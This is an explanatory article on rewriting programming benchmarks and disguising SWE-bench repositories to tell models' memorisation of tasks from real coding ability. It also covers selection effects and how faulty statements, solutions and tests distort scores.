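The loop runs for at most ten rounds per seed and ends early after three accepted problems or four consecutive failures. In one seed, "Uniqueness", the task is to find the person with the largest value that nobody else has. The first accepted version applies this task to many stretches of the list, and the second applies it to paths through a tree.

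The checks are weakest on the largest inputs, which are often why the problem needs a better algorithm. The brute-force solver can't finish these inputs, so the edited solution alone determines the expected output. As in EvoEval, the checks can also miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Some subjects have no practical brute-force solver. For SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the evaluator model instead tries up to three times to solve the new problem from its statement alone. The problem passes if the best attempt succeeds on at least half of the tests. This check can catch a statement that leaves out an important convention, but a problem can still pass when the best attempt fails up to half of the tests.

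### What the loop adds

*BenchEvolver* tested parts of its method separately on 65 LiveCodeBench seeds. In one variant, the generator wrote the problem statement first, and in another, it edited the solution first but had no memory of earlier rounds. The table adds up the published results for easy, medium and hard seeds.

| Generator | Method | Seeds with an accepted problem | Validity rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
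| GPT-5.4-mini | Statement first | 29 of 65 (44.6%) | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Solution first, no memory | 37 of 65 (56.9%) | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Full method | 45 of 65 (69.2%) | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full method | 48 of 65 (73.8%) | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full method | 36 of 65 (55.4%) | 93.4% |

Both the order of work and the memory seem to help. The gap between the full method and the statement-first variant was widest on hard seeds, where the full method succeeded with 12 of 20 and the variant with 6. But the variant produced harder problems from 29 seeds, so it does more than lengthen statements. About a fifth of its accepted problems were faulty, which is a more obvious weakness.

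The exact validity rates are uncertain, partly because Claude Opus 4.7, rather than people, judged the problems afterwards. Each seed can yield up to three problems, so a rate of 97.7% corresponds to roughly one to three faulty problems, and 86.2% to roughly five to fifteen. Using Gemini 3 Flash instead of GPT-5.4-mini as the generator lowered the rate by almost eight points with the method unchanged. Anyone who adopts the method would therefore need to measure the validity rate again for their own generator.

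### LiveCodeBench-Plus

*BenchEvolver* built a benchmark for strong models from medium and hard problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench. A panel of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash solved 31 of 52 medium problems easily enough for them to count as saturated, and 23 of these yielded 35 new problems. Of 80 hard problems, 57 were saturated for a panel of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 43 of these yielded 55 new problems. Gemini 3 Flash generated the medium set and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the hard one. The paper then tested eight models, including the four from the panels.

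The final benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, has 91 problems. Of these, 64 come from the 90 new problems. To be included, a new problem had to score at least 3 out of 5 for quality and have an average pass@1 between 5% and 75% across the eight models. The other 27 are original LiveCodeBench problems, subject to the same 75% upper limit on average pass@1.

| Model | Medium seeds | Medium rewrites | Hard seeds | Hard rewrites | Drop on hard set (points) | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
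|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 78.6% | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 74.3% | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 73.6% | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 97.8% | 67.1% | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0% | 67.1% | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 | 40.1% |
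| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.7% | 59.3% | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.7% | 57.1% | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 | 27.5% |
| Average | 96.5% | 69.6% | 87.0% | 45.7% | 41.3 | 46.3% |

Rewriting the problems widened the range of the models' scores from 22.7 points on the hard seeds to 40.6 on the rewrites. Scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus run from 27.5% to 62.6%, which is easily enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only about three problems. None of the eight models is a Claude model, although Claude Fable 5.1 was first on the Vals AI list for the original benchmark.

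The individual drops are not a reliable ranking of how much each model had memorised. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most, at 60.5 points, and Qwen 3.7 Max the least, at 15.8. But DeepSeek's results closely resemble those of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that did slightly worse on both the hard seeds and their rewrites. Within the GPT family, the drop shrinks from 58.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 45.1 for GPT-5.4 and 34.8 for GPT-5.5. A difference in ability would produce this pattern without any memorisation. DeepSeek's settings may also have contributed to its drop, since it ran in a high thinking mode with a limit of ten minutes per call, and long reasoning on a hard problem could exceed the limit.

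Qwen had the lowest score of all eight models on the hard seeds but the second-highest on their rewrites. Its small drop is partly due to its low score on the seeds, so the drop is not good evidence that Qwen relied less on memory.

### Problems chosen because models failed them

Some of the drop comes from selection, because the seeds are problems that the panel solved and the new problems are ones that it failed more often. Suppose that the generator made no problem any harder, and that two models each solved every problem in 90% of attempts. If each model made four attempts per problem, about 19% of problems would get six or fewer passes out of eight. If six passes were low enough for acceptance, and the loop gave up on a seed after four rejections, 56% of seeds would yield an accepted problem that was no harder than the seed. The models' scores on these problems would return to about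 90% in a second test.

The published scores suggest that chance of this kind is not the main explanation. On the hard set, the two models that had selected the problems lost 42.4 points on average, and the six others lost 40.9. On the medium set, the losses were 28.7 and 26.2 points. If the new problems had been hard only because the panel was unlucky, the other models' scores should have fallen much less.

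People found the rewritten problems harder too. In a blind study reported in *BenchEvolver*, six expert competitors rated 207 rewrites and their 72 seed problems. Their median difficulty estimate on the Codeforces scale was 1125, a beginner's level, for the seeds and 2100 for the rewrites. Average clarity was also higher for the rewrites, at 4.83 out of 5 compared with 4.45, so confusing statements are unlikely to be the reason the rewrites seemed harder. The experts found 30 categories of algorithm in the rewrites and 19 in the seeds, but this comparison is less informative because there were almost three times as many rewrites.

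Selection can still distort a comparison between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in tests of language understanding in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They removed the examples that one model, the adversary, found easy, and repeated this with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries led to lower scores, but the ranking of the other models depended heavily on which adversary was used. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model scored disproportionately badly. *BenchEvolver* left Claude models off the panels partly because including them might have steered the generator towards weaknesses specific to Claude. The same concern applies to the GPT and Gemini models that were on the panels.

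Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Filtering for difficulty can likewise keep invalid programming problems, because every model fails a problem with a wrong answer key. In *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of rewritten competition problems, experts judged 1.8% of a general sample of 113 problems invalid. Among 115 problems that no model had solved, the team found nine invalid ones (7.8%) and removed them. LiveCodeBench-Plus uses human review and the minimum pass@1 of 5% to guard against invalid problems.

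The 75% ceiling creates another circularity. Eight models' scores determined which problems entered LiveCodeBench-Plus, and the same models were then tested on it, so their average of 46.3% partly reflects that rule. A ninth model could score higher simply because nobody had removed the problems it solves easily.

LiveCodeBench-Plus can still separate strong models but, as with EvoEval's *difficult* set, a drop on harder problems can't show whether a model relied on memorisation. The 27 original problems in the final set are also old enough for models to have memorised them. Even a new problem can closely resemble one already online. For example, the version of "Uniqueness" about stretches of a list resembles "One Occurrence", a Codeforces problem that asks for any value appearing exactly once in a given stretch.

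### Merging competition problems

EvoEval's *combine* set merged pairs of short exercises, and Zheng and colleagues do the same with problems from programming contests. Their generator, o4-mini, either chains two problems together or fuses them into one. In other rewrites, it changes the story or a rule, or enlarges the input so that a slow program runs out of time.

Chaining can leave both old solutions intact. In one seed, a party travels past dishes that each put some of its members to sleep, and past clans that join if the party is large enough. The task is to find the smallest party that can finish the journey. In the other seed, the task is to choose two separate stretches of a list with the largest possible total. In the merged problem, a chef recruits people from two stretches of districts and then makes the journey, and the task is to find how many people he needs before recruiting.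 A larger party is never a disadvantage, so a model that had memorised both solutions would only need to subtract the second seed's answer from the first's, and give zero if the result is negative.

The merged statement is also faulty because it assumes that the chef can always choose stretches with a non-negative total. The constraints allow every district to have a negative value, and even allow the required gap between the two stretches to be too long for both to fit.

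Fusion changes a problem more, by combining two seeds into one. One seed asks whether a string can become a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, after removing *k* characters. Another asks for a stretch of a list in which odd and even numbers alternate. The fused problem is to remove exactly *k* numbers so that the rest can be arranged into a palindrome with alternating odd and even numbers. GPT-4o and a Gemini model only counted the odd and even numbers. This check would accept 1, 2, 3 with *k* = 0, although no arrangement of these numbers is a palindrome.

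Zheng and colleagues call failures of this kind "seed-problem regression", meaning that the model falls back on the memorised logic of the seed. This example doesn't fit the description well. A solution to the palindrome seed counts the characters that occur an odd number of times, and a solution to the other seed looks for an alternating run. Counting odd numbers solves neither, so the models seem to have oversimplified the new problem rather than reused a memorised solution.

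In a second example, the seed asks for the subset with the largest product from a list of fewer than 13 numbers, so a program can easily try every subset. The rewrite asks for exactly *K* numbers from a list of up to 200. Models from the Qwen and Llama families still wrote programs that try every combination, although there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 100 numbers from 200. The models may have reused the seed's method, or may not have found a faster one.

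On 132 problems made from early LiveCodeBench seeds, scores fell by an average of 31.2%. Some models did well on problems with new stories, while chained and fused problems caused the largest losses. As in EvoEval, the rewrites that add the most work lower scores the most. Here too, part of the drop comes from the choice of seeds, because models had previously done well on them.

Zheng and colleagues then rewrote some of the rewritten problems again. On the resulting 68 problems, scores fell by only a further 7.9% on average. The team suggests that the first rewrite removed the benefit of memorised answers and the second tested reasoning alone. However, the selection of seeds could produce the same pattern. The original seeds were problems that models had done well on, whereas the team picked the problems for the second round at random, so only the first drop includes a return to more ordinary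 scores.

Merging concepts that often occur together in existing problems should give more natural problems, but these are also more likely to resemble problems in a model's training data. *QueST* (2025), a method for generating training problems, merges such concepts, then keeps the hardest of eight results to train its generator. UniCode also uses unusual pairs, such as string manipulation with game theory.

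Models may recombine familiar ideas even when they aren't told to merge anything. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models add, remove or change conditions in one Codeforces problem at a time, much as eight human problem setters had described doing. The new problems were on average 334 rating points harder than the originals. But most of them combined known techniques or embedded them in familiar settings, and few required a new way of thinking. Such problems are useful for testing whether a model knows the techniques and can combine them, but they favour a model that has learned many techniques over one that is better at devising new ones.

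About 4.2% of the AutoCode problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them. This supports the idea behind *BenchEvolver* that a model can write problems it can't solve, though it suggests that such problems are rare unless the method is designed to find them. Models were poor judges of what they had written. Ratings by OpenAI's o3 correlated with those of human experts at only 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty, while the experts' quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.71. A judge model like the one in step 5 of the loop is therefore a doubtful substitute for the human review that LiveCodeBench-Plus received.

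### Adding complexity to existing code

The *GeneBench* method, from *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, makes code harder to follow without changing what it does. It applies to tasks in which the model receives a program and must predict its input or output, translate it into Java, or fix a bug in it.

The method uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly changes candidates and keeps the best. It starts with one program and applies some of 22 kinds of change, such as adding nested loops, moving code into another file or running part of it in a separate thread. It discards versions that fail the original tests or become too hard to read. It then takes the most complex fifth of the versions that best balance complexity and readability and changes them again, for up to an hour.

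Seven features determine complexity, including nesting, calls to outside libraries and dependencies between classes. The algorithm compares each feature with its average in the faulty classes from SWE-bench. A program scores 1 if it reaches the average on all seven. The transformation raised the mean score from 0.08 to 0.21, so by this measure the programs became more complicated but remained far simpler than real software.

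One example is a short function that removes characters from the start of a string and capitalises its last letter. The transformed version adds a thread, a queue, a decorator (a wrapper around a function) and a second file. It also runs a statistical test on six arbitrary numbers and ignores the result. Real programs also contain threads and statistical tests, but usually because the task needs them. A drop in scores may therefore mean that a model struggles with realistic complexity, or only that pointless code distracts it.

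Across 13 models and five combinations of task and benchmark, scores fell by a relative average of 35.2%, or about 14.5 percentage points. Very weak models strongly affect the relative figure. For example, CodeLlama-13B fell from 4.8% to 0.8% on translation, which counts as a drop of 83.3%. The two reasoning models lost much less, with average drops of 14.9% for o4-mini and 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

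These drops have an advantage over those on LiveCodeBench-Plus because the genetic algorithm selects programs by their complexity, without using the tested models' scores, so selection doesn't build a drop into the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro chooses natural names for the variables, but the team left Gemini models out of the evaluation.

*GeneBench* also proposes the transformed programs as a substitute for real repair tasks. On average, the models repaired 20.6% of the transformed programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and resolved 17.6% of 94 selected SWE-bench tasks. Individual models' results differed much more between the two. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B repaired 29.0% of the ClassEval programs and resolved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-4o repaired 21.0% and resolved 47.9%. The transformed programs would therefore be a poor guide to which of these two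 models to use for real repair tasks.

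## Rewriting repositories for coding agents

A task in SWE-bench comes with a whole software project, so the issue text is only a small part of what a model may remember. The model works as a coding agent, listing folders, searching for names, opening and editing files, and running programs until it submits a patch. Rewording the issue leaves the project's code unchanged, including file and function names that the model may know well. Many tasks also come from the same project. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 of the 2,294 tasks under Django.

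### Rewording the request

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) rewrote GitHub issues to read like the requests developers type into coding tools. An issue is often a detailed report, while a developer may type only "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that these rewrites change several things at once, so a lower score could come from the casual style or from the missing details.

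Kim and colleagues analysed 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with incidental information such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse. The team then had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of each issue by the kind of information they convey, such as the failure, the desired behaviour or the steps that reproduce the bug, and rewrite them in a casual style. They made several versions of each of 381 tasks by including or leaving out each kind of information, and kept the task's code and tests the same.

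Seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average when they received the realistic requests. The style of the requests had little effect on scores. When four of the models received casual versions that kept all the information, their average score didn't change on bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points on requests for new features, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores on bug fixes by 8.0 points.

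If anything, this drop suggests that the models were using the issue text rather than memorised fixes. A model that can recall a fix from a fragment of the issue, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's probes, doesn't need a description of the desired behaviour. But the steady scores after casual rewording don't rule out memorisation, because the rewrites keep code, error messages and file paths word for word, and any of these can identify a famous project.

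### Naming the file from the issue alone

A model that has memorised a project may be able to locate a bug without seeing the code. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it matched any file in the reference solution.

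| Source of the issues | Tasks | Correct file named, range over models |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 245 | below 53% |

In 27% of the Verified tasks, the issue description contains a file path or an import statement, which can give away the answer. The ordering stayed the same when Liang and colleagues left those tasks out.

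Scores on newer issues from the same projects are only about eight to ten points lower than on Verified, so most of the models' success must come from knowing the projects or from clues in the issues. Recall of particular benchmark tasks could explain the difference, but OpenAI's reviewers had also removed vague issues from Verified, which probably makes its files easier to guess. Most of the "newer" issues are newer than SWE-bench, but not necessarily newer than the models' training data.

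A second experiment gives better evidence that the models had seen the particular code. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the reference solution changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. Up to 34.9% of the five-token sequences in the answers matched the real code on Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects. Knowledge of a project's general style probably doesn't explain the gap between its older and newer issues, because it should have helped almost as much on both. However, the fixes in Verified have been public for longer, so a model could have learned them from the projects' own code without seeing the benchmark.

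*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every edited file for 65% of the Verified tasks. It did so for only 12% of issues from five other popular projects in the BeetleBox collection, and for 12% and 17% of the tasks in two sets from SWE-rebench.

This measure exaggerates the gap, because naming every file is harder when a fix changes several. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that more than 80% of the Verified tasks change a single file. When one correct file was enough, Claude scored 73% on Verified, 43% on BeetleBox and about 35% on both SWE-rebench sets. Given a list of the project's files, it scored 84% on Verified, 69% on BeetleBox, and 74% and 87% on SWE-rebench. An agent can get such a list with one command,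 so knowing the names in advance may save it time more often than it determines whether the agent succeeds.

### Disguising the whole project

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, change the project as well as the issue. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, uses a random seed to produce a different version of the repository for each run. It works at four levels, which a tester can apply separately or together:

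1. Level 1 rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases it, another checks that no requirement has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. Level 2 gives new names to the project's folders, files, classes, functions and variables.
3. Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file. A program works out which definitions must come before others and picks a random order that respects this.
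4. Level 4 replaces the code around the bug with different code that behaves in the same way, bug included.

Level 2 is the most elaborate. A program collects the names that the project defines, leaving out those from Python or outside libraries. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. For example, Django's `QuerySet`, a class that represents a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names that contain `Query` can use `Ledger` too. The new names follow Python's conventions for capital letters and underscores.

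The files on disk keep their real names, so the builder doesn't have to rename thousands of references in a working project, where one missed reference could break it. A translator between the agent and the command line shows the agent the new names and changes them back to the real ones in its commands before they run. Because the mapping is reversible, the benchmark's original tests can still check the final patch.

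The translator can also make mistakes, because some names don't exist until the program runs and an agent may search for part of a name or for a pattern. The real names still work underneath, so a remembered Django path might succeed if the translator lets it through unchanged. To limit such errors, the translator records the substitutions it makes during a session and reverses only those.

Levels 3 and 4 change the files, so they need a different safeguard. Chen and colleagues run the benchmark's tests on each changed repository before the agent sees it. The tests that passed on the original code must still pass, and the tests for the bug must still fail. The second condition matters because a language model may accidentally fix the bug while rewriting the code, leaving the agent with nothing to fix.

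These two conditions don't establish that the task is still solvable. A rewrite could add a second bug that no existing test detects until the agent has fixed the first. To catch this, a builder could apply an equivalent of the developers' fix to the changed code and check that all the tests pass.

To save computing time, Chen and colleagues apply Levels 3 and 4 only to files that the reference solution changes. This probably makes the measured effect of these levels smaller than it would be across a whole project. Rewriting only these files could also reveal where the bug is. If a builder doesn't commit the rewrites before the agent starts, a command that lists modified files will show the agent which files to fix.

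### Recall before the test and scores after it

Chen and colleagues first checked how much the models could recall about SWE-bench Verified. Each model received a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, without the code, the tests or the reference solution. Human experts then revealed more of the issue in rounds, from general to specific. After each round, they searched the model's answer for task-specific information that the prompt hadn't yet contained. They recorded whether the model had recalled a file or symbol, the logic of the repair, or details of the patch or tests.

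For every model, the experts found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing, because the 65% seems to include tasks for which a model named only a file or a function. Liang and colleagues' models could name the right file for at least half of the newer issues from the same projects. A skilled programmer might also guess the logic of a repair from half an issue. To tell how much of the 65% is recall, the same experts would need to grade answers about issues that no model could have seen.

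In the main experiment, all models used the same simple agent program, with a limit of 250 actions per task. The scores are averages over three disguised versions of each task.

| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Level 1: reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Level 2: new names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
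| Level 3: new order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Level 4: equivalent code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
| Average actions, original | 20.5 | 11.3 | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| Average actions, all four levels | 33.1 | 19.8 | 99.8 | 92.4 |

Scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points with all four levels on. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, as Kim and colleagues found for style. Renaming caused most of the drop. It lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four levels together, and accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT-5.1 lost. GPT-5.4-mini also lost several points from the reordering and the equivalent code.

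Gemini's drop of 14.4 points isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. They ran the other three models on all 500 tasks, and those results would allow a better test of whether recall causes the drop. If it does, a model should lose more on tasks whose patch it could recall than on tasks about which it could recall nothing.

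The agents also took more actions on the disguised projects. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions of two models by purpose and found that 83.6% of DeepSeek's and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's were exploration (moving around the project, searching, reading and running small experiments). The rest were editing and testing. This fits the idea that the agents had trouble finding their way around, but the figures are harder to interpret without the share of exploration in an ordinary run. If an agent already spends four-fifths of its actions exploring, the disguise has made the whole process longer without changing the mix of actions.

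In one Django task, the agent took much longer to find the faulty code when the project was disguised. Django generates methods such as `get_FOO_display`, and the bug makes it overwrite the programmer's own version. In the original project, the agent searched for that name in `django/db/models/` almost at once and found the faulty code. In the disguised project, it looked through folders, source files and tests before finding the same code in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch.

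That run came close to the limit of 250 actions. DeepSeek averaged almost 100 actions per disguised task, so some of its runs may have hit the limit before finishing. A higher limit might therefore recover part of its lost score. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 20 actions and its score fell more, so the limit probably isn't the main cause of its drop.

### Harder to recognise or harder to solve

Rewriting a repository can also lower scores by making the project harder to work in, as *GeneBench* did with smaller programs. Li and colleagues did this deliberately with SWE-bench Verified, without changing how the software behaves. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and placed near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened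 rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

SchrodingerRepo adds no decoys or detours, but new names can also mislead. `QuerySet` gives a newcomer a rough idea of what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect outside bug fixing, on 144 questions about how three other projects work. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100, while DeepSeek lost less than half a point. A model can't answer these questions by recalling a benchmark patch, so GPT-5.4-mini either knew the projects or found the new names less helpful.

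To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied all four levels of it to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set, which were created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions. Its average number of actions rose 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1, and the amount of text it read rose 22%. On SWE-bench Verified, the same disguise had raised these figures by 76% and 255%.

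Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve. The control supports this, but it tested only one model, and its score of 17.27% is just 19 of 110 tasks. If the disguise had lowered the score by 11.2 points, as on Verified, the number solved would have fallen from 19 to about 7, so the control makes a loss of that size very unlikely. But GPT-5.4-mini solved less than half of Verified before the disguise, so the 11.2-point drop there was 24% of its successes. A 24% loss on the control would be only four or five tasks.

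Ordinary variation could hide a loss that small. Suppose five tasks went from solved to failed and five others went from failed to solved. The net change would be zero, with a margin of error of about six tasks either way. Averaging over several disguised versions reduces this margin, but with only 19 tasks, the two identical percentages are still less precise than they look.

The low baseline causes another problem. The few new tasks that GPT-5.4-mini can solve are probably the easiest ones, where the issue leads directly to the faulty line and names elsewhere in the project hardly matter. Tasks the model can only just solve should be more sensitive to the disguise. Verified, where the model solves almost half the tasks, probably has more of these.

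A stronger model would make the control much more informative. Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 57.6% of a different set of tasks in the December 2025 update of SWE-rebench. At that rate, a model would solve about 63 of 110 tasks, and a 24% loss would be about 15 tasks. The leading models also need testing on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified, because the models Chen and colleagues tested scored far below Claude Opus 5, the leader in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

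The number of actions is stronger evidence than the pass rate, because all 110 tasks contribute to it and the difference between increases of 8% and 76% is large. But most of the new tasks probably come from projects that are less famous than Django, so the two sets differ in familiarity as well as age. If GPT-5.4-mini had learned little about those projects in training, new names would have made little difference. Chen and colleagues also noticed that, among the new tasks, the number of actions rose more in older and more widely used projects. The model can't have memorised the fixes for these issues, so the new names probably kept it from using its general knowledge of the projects.

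### Knowing Django

A developer who has used Django for years knows that the code for database fields is in `django/db/models/fields`. Employers pay for this kind of knowledge and don't consider it cheating. A model that has it is more useful to a company whose software uses Django, and a test that renames everything will underestimate how well the model does on that company's code.

The disguised version is probably the better guide for a company with private code. Models haven't read tutorials about that company's classes, and the disguise removes the advantage they get from having read about Django's. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories, and doubts whether its results carry over to closed-source code. Disguised Django is still an imperfect stand-in for such code, because it keeps Django's design and because a company's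 names usually make sense to its own staff.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage for Pydantic, a Python library that checks data. Models had to update a program from version 1 of the library to version 2 without access to the program's files or any documentation. In 32 of 36 attempts, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed everything in Pydantic, 66 of 70 attempts by seven models passed the same 24. The models had evidently learned much the same things about Pydantic and could no longer apply them after the renaming. The tests they passed only with the original names measure legitimate knowledge, because version 2 is public and programmers are meant to learn how it works.

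An agent can usually replace such knowledge by reading. Mohammadi and colleagues also invented four libraries that no model could know. Without the files, none of 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. The agents could still find everything they needed in the disguised Django repository, which may be why they took many more actions but lost a fairly small share of their successes.

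Remembering the original code can also cause a model to make mistakes. When Mohammadi and colleagues renamed only some of Pydantic's names, models often went back to the originals or mixed old and new names in one file. The share of renamed items with such a mixture rose from 8% to 39% as the number of changed names rose from five to nineteen. An agent that knows Django well could similarly fail because it writes Django's real names into a disguised project. A benchmark builder who has the name mapping can measure how often this happens by automatically counting the original names in failed patches.

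Testers can separate knowledge of Django from recall of the benchmark by applying the same renaming to the benchmark's Django tasks and to equally hard Django issues from after the model's training. If the model's score fell equally on both sets, general knowledge of Django would be enough to explain the drop. A larger drop on the benchmark tasks would suggest that the model had seen those tasks or their fixes.

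*BenchChecker* draws the same distinction without rewriting anything. It tests whether a model has seen a repository, then checks whether the benchmark's fix was in the project's code shortly before the model's training data ended. If both are true, the model has probably seen the fix, perhaps as ordinary code in the project. Removing such tasks lowered the scores of leading submissions by more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025.

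This trend suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the fix. Part of the trend may come from saturation, because a model that solves nearly all the tasks will also solve nearly all of those left after the removal. The remaining tasks may also differ in difficulty, since the developers later replaced the fixes for many of them.

Other benchmark makers, including Pigott, avoid famous code. DeepSWE, which Pigott considers the closest comparable benchmark, has 113 original tasks from 91 repositories, so no single project can dominate it as Django dominates SWE-bench. A low score on such tasks may reflect unfamiliar code or harder tasks, and these benchmarks have no familiar version of each task for comparison.

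## Checking that the rewritten problems are sound

Comparing a model's scores on familiar and rewritten tasks is informative only if both versions are sound. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A language model that writes its own statements, solutions and tests can break this rule in several ways, most of which lower scores, as losing a memorised answer would.

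### Faults in statements, solutions and tests

Tests often require behaviour that the problem statement doesn't specify. In one SWE-bench Verified task, Django's date-selection form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the hidden test accepts only the string "0-0-0" as the result. A programmer who stopped the crash by returning the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test. *Relic* (2026) gives the rule that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the statement requires support for JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can fairly use an unusual JSON file, but not a YAML file.

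A problem statement can also contradict the tests. In a SWE-bench Pro task from a project called *webclients*, the interface description lists the input as an `Element`, but the hidden test passes a `Document`. These are different kinds of object in browser code, so a program written for one may fail on the other.

A wrong reference solution can do more damage. Rewriting methods usually run the solution to produce the expected outputs, so any test that reaches the mistake will expect a wrong output. The malformed binary number `101b` came from such a solution. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks without changing any reference solution, probably because each project's own developers had already accepted the code. Generated solutions haven't been through that check, so we can learn little from audits of human-made benchmarks about how often generated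 solutions will be wrong.

Weak tests, by contrast, let wrong programs pass. A task from *flipt* asks for a cache, which stores results so that the software can reuse them, but the tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stores nothing passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading agents, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. According to *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), only 13.6% of benchmarks that use test cases report how much of the code their tests run.

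The generator sometimes changes a requirement without anyone noticing. For example, the DyCodeEval story about blog posts seemed to ask for repeated words to be removed. A single test with a repeated word would expose the ambiguity, but someone would still have to decide whether a correct program should remove repeated words.

The last fault is a rewritten problem so close to the seed that the seed's solution still solves it, such as EvoEval's `below_one`. A model that has memorised the seed will score higher on these near-copies, so a benchmark with many of them will underestimate memorisation.

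### How faults change a score

Let *s* be the share of sound problems that a model solves, and *u* the share of problems that no correct program can pass. If the faults are spread at random, the expected score is

$$(1-u)\,s$$

If 20% of the rewritten problems are impossible, a model that would solve 85% of sound problems scores 0.8 × 85% = 68%, a fall of 17 points without any memorisation. A model that would solve 40% scores 32%, a fall of eight points. Impossible problems therefore take more points off stronger models, but they reduce every model's score by the same proportion, in this case a fifth.

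Weak tests help weaker models more. If the tests for a share *w* of the problems accept a fraction *f* of wrong programs, the score becomes

$$(1-u)\,s + w f (1-s)$$

With *w* = 20% and *f* = 50%, the stronger model gains 1.5 points and the weaker one gains 6, bringing their scores to 69.5% and 38%. The true gap of 45 points has shrunk to 31.5. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the stronger model had relied more on memory.

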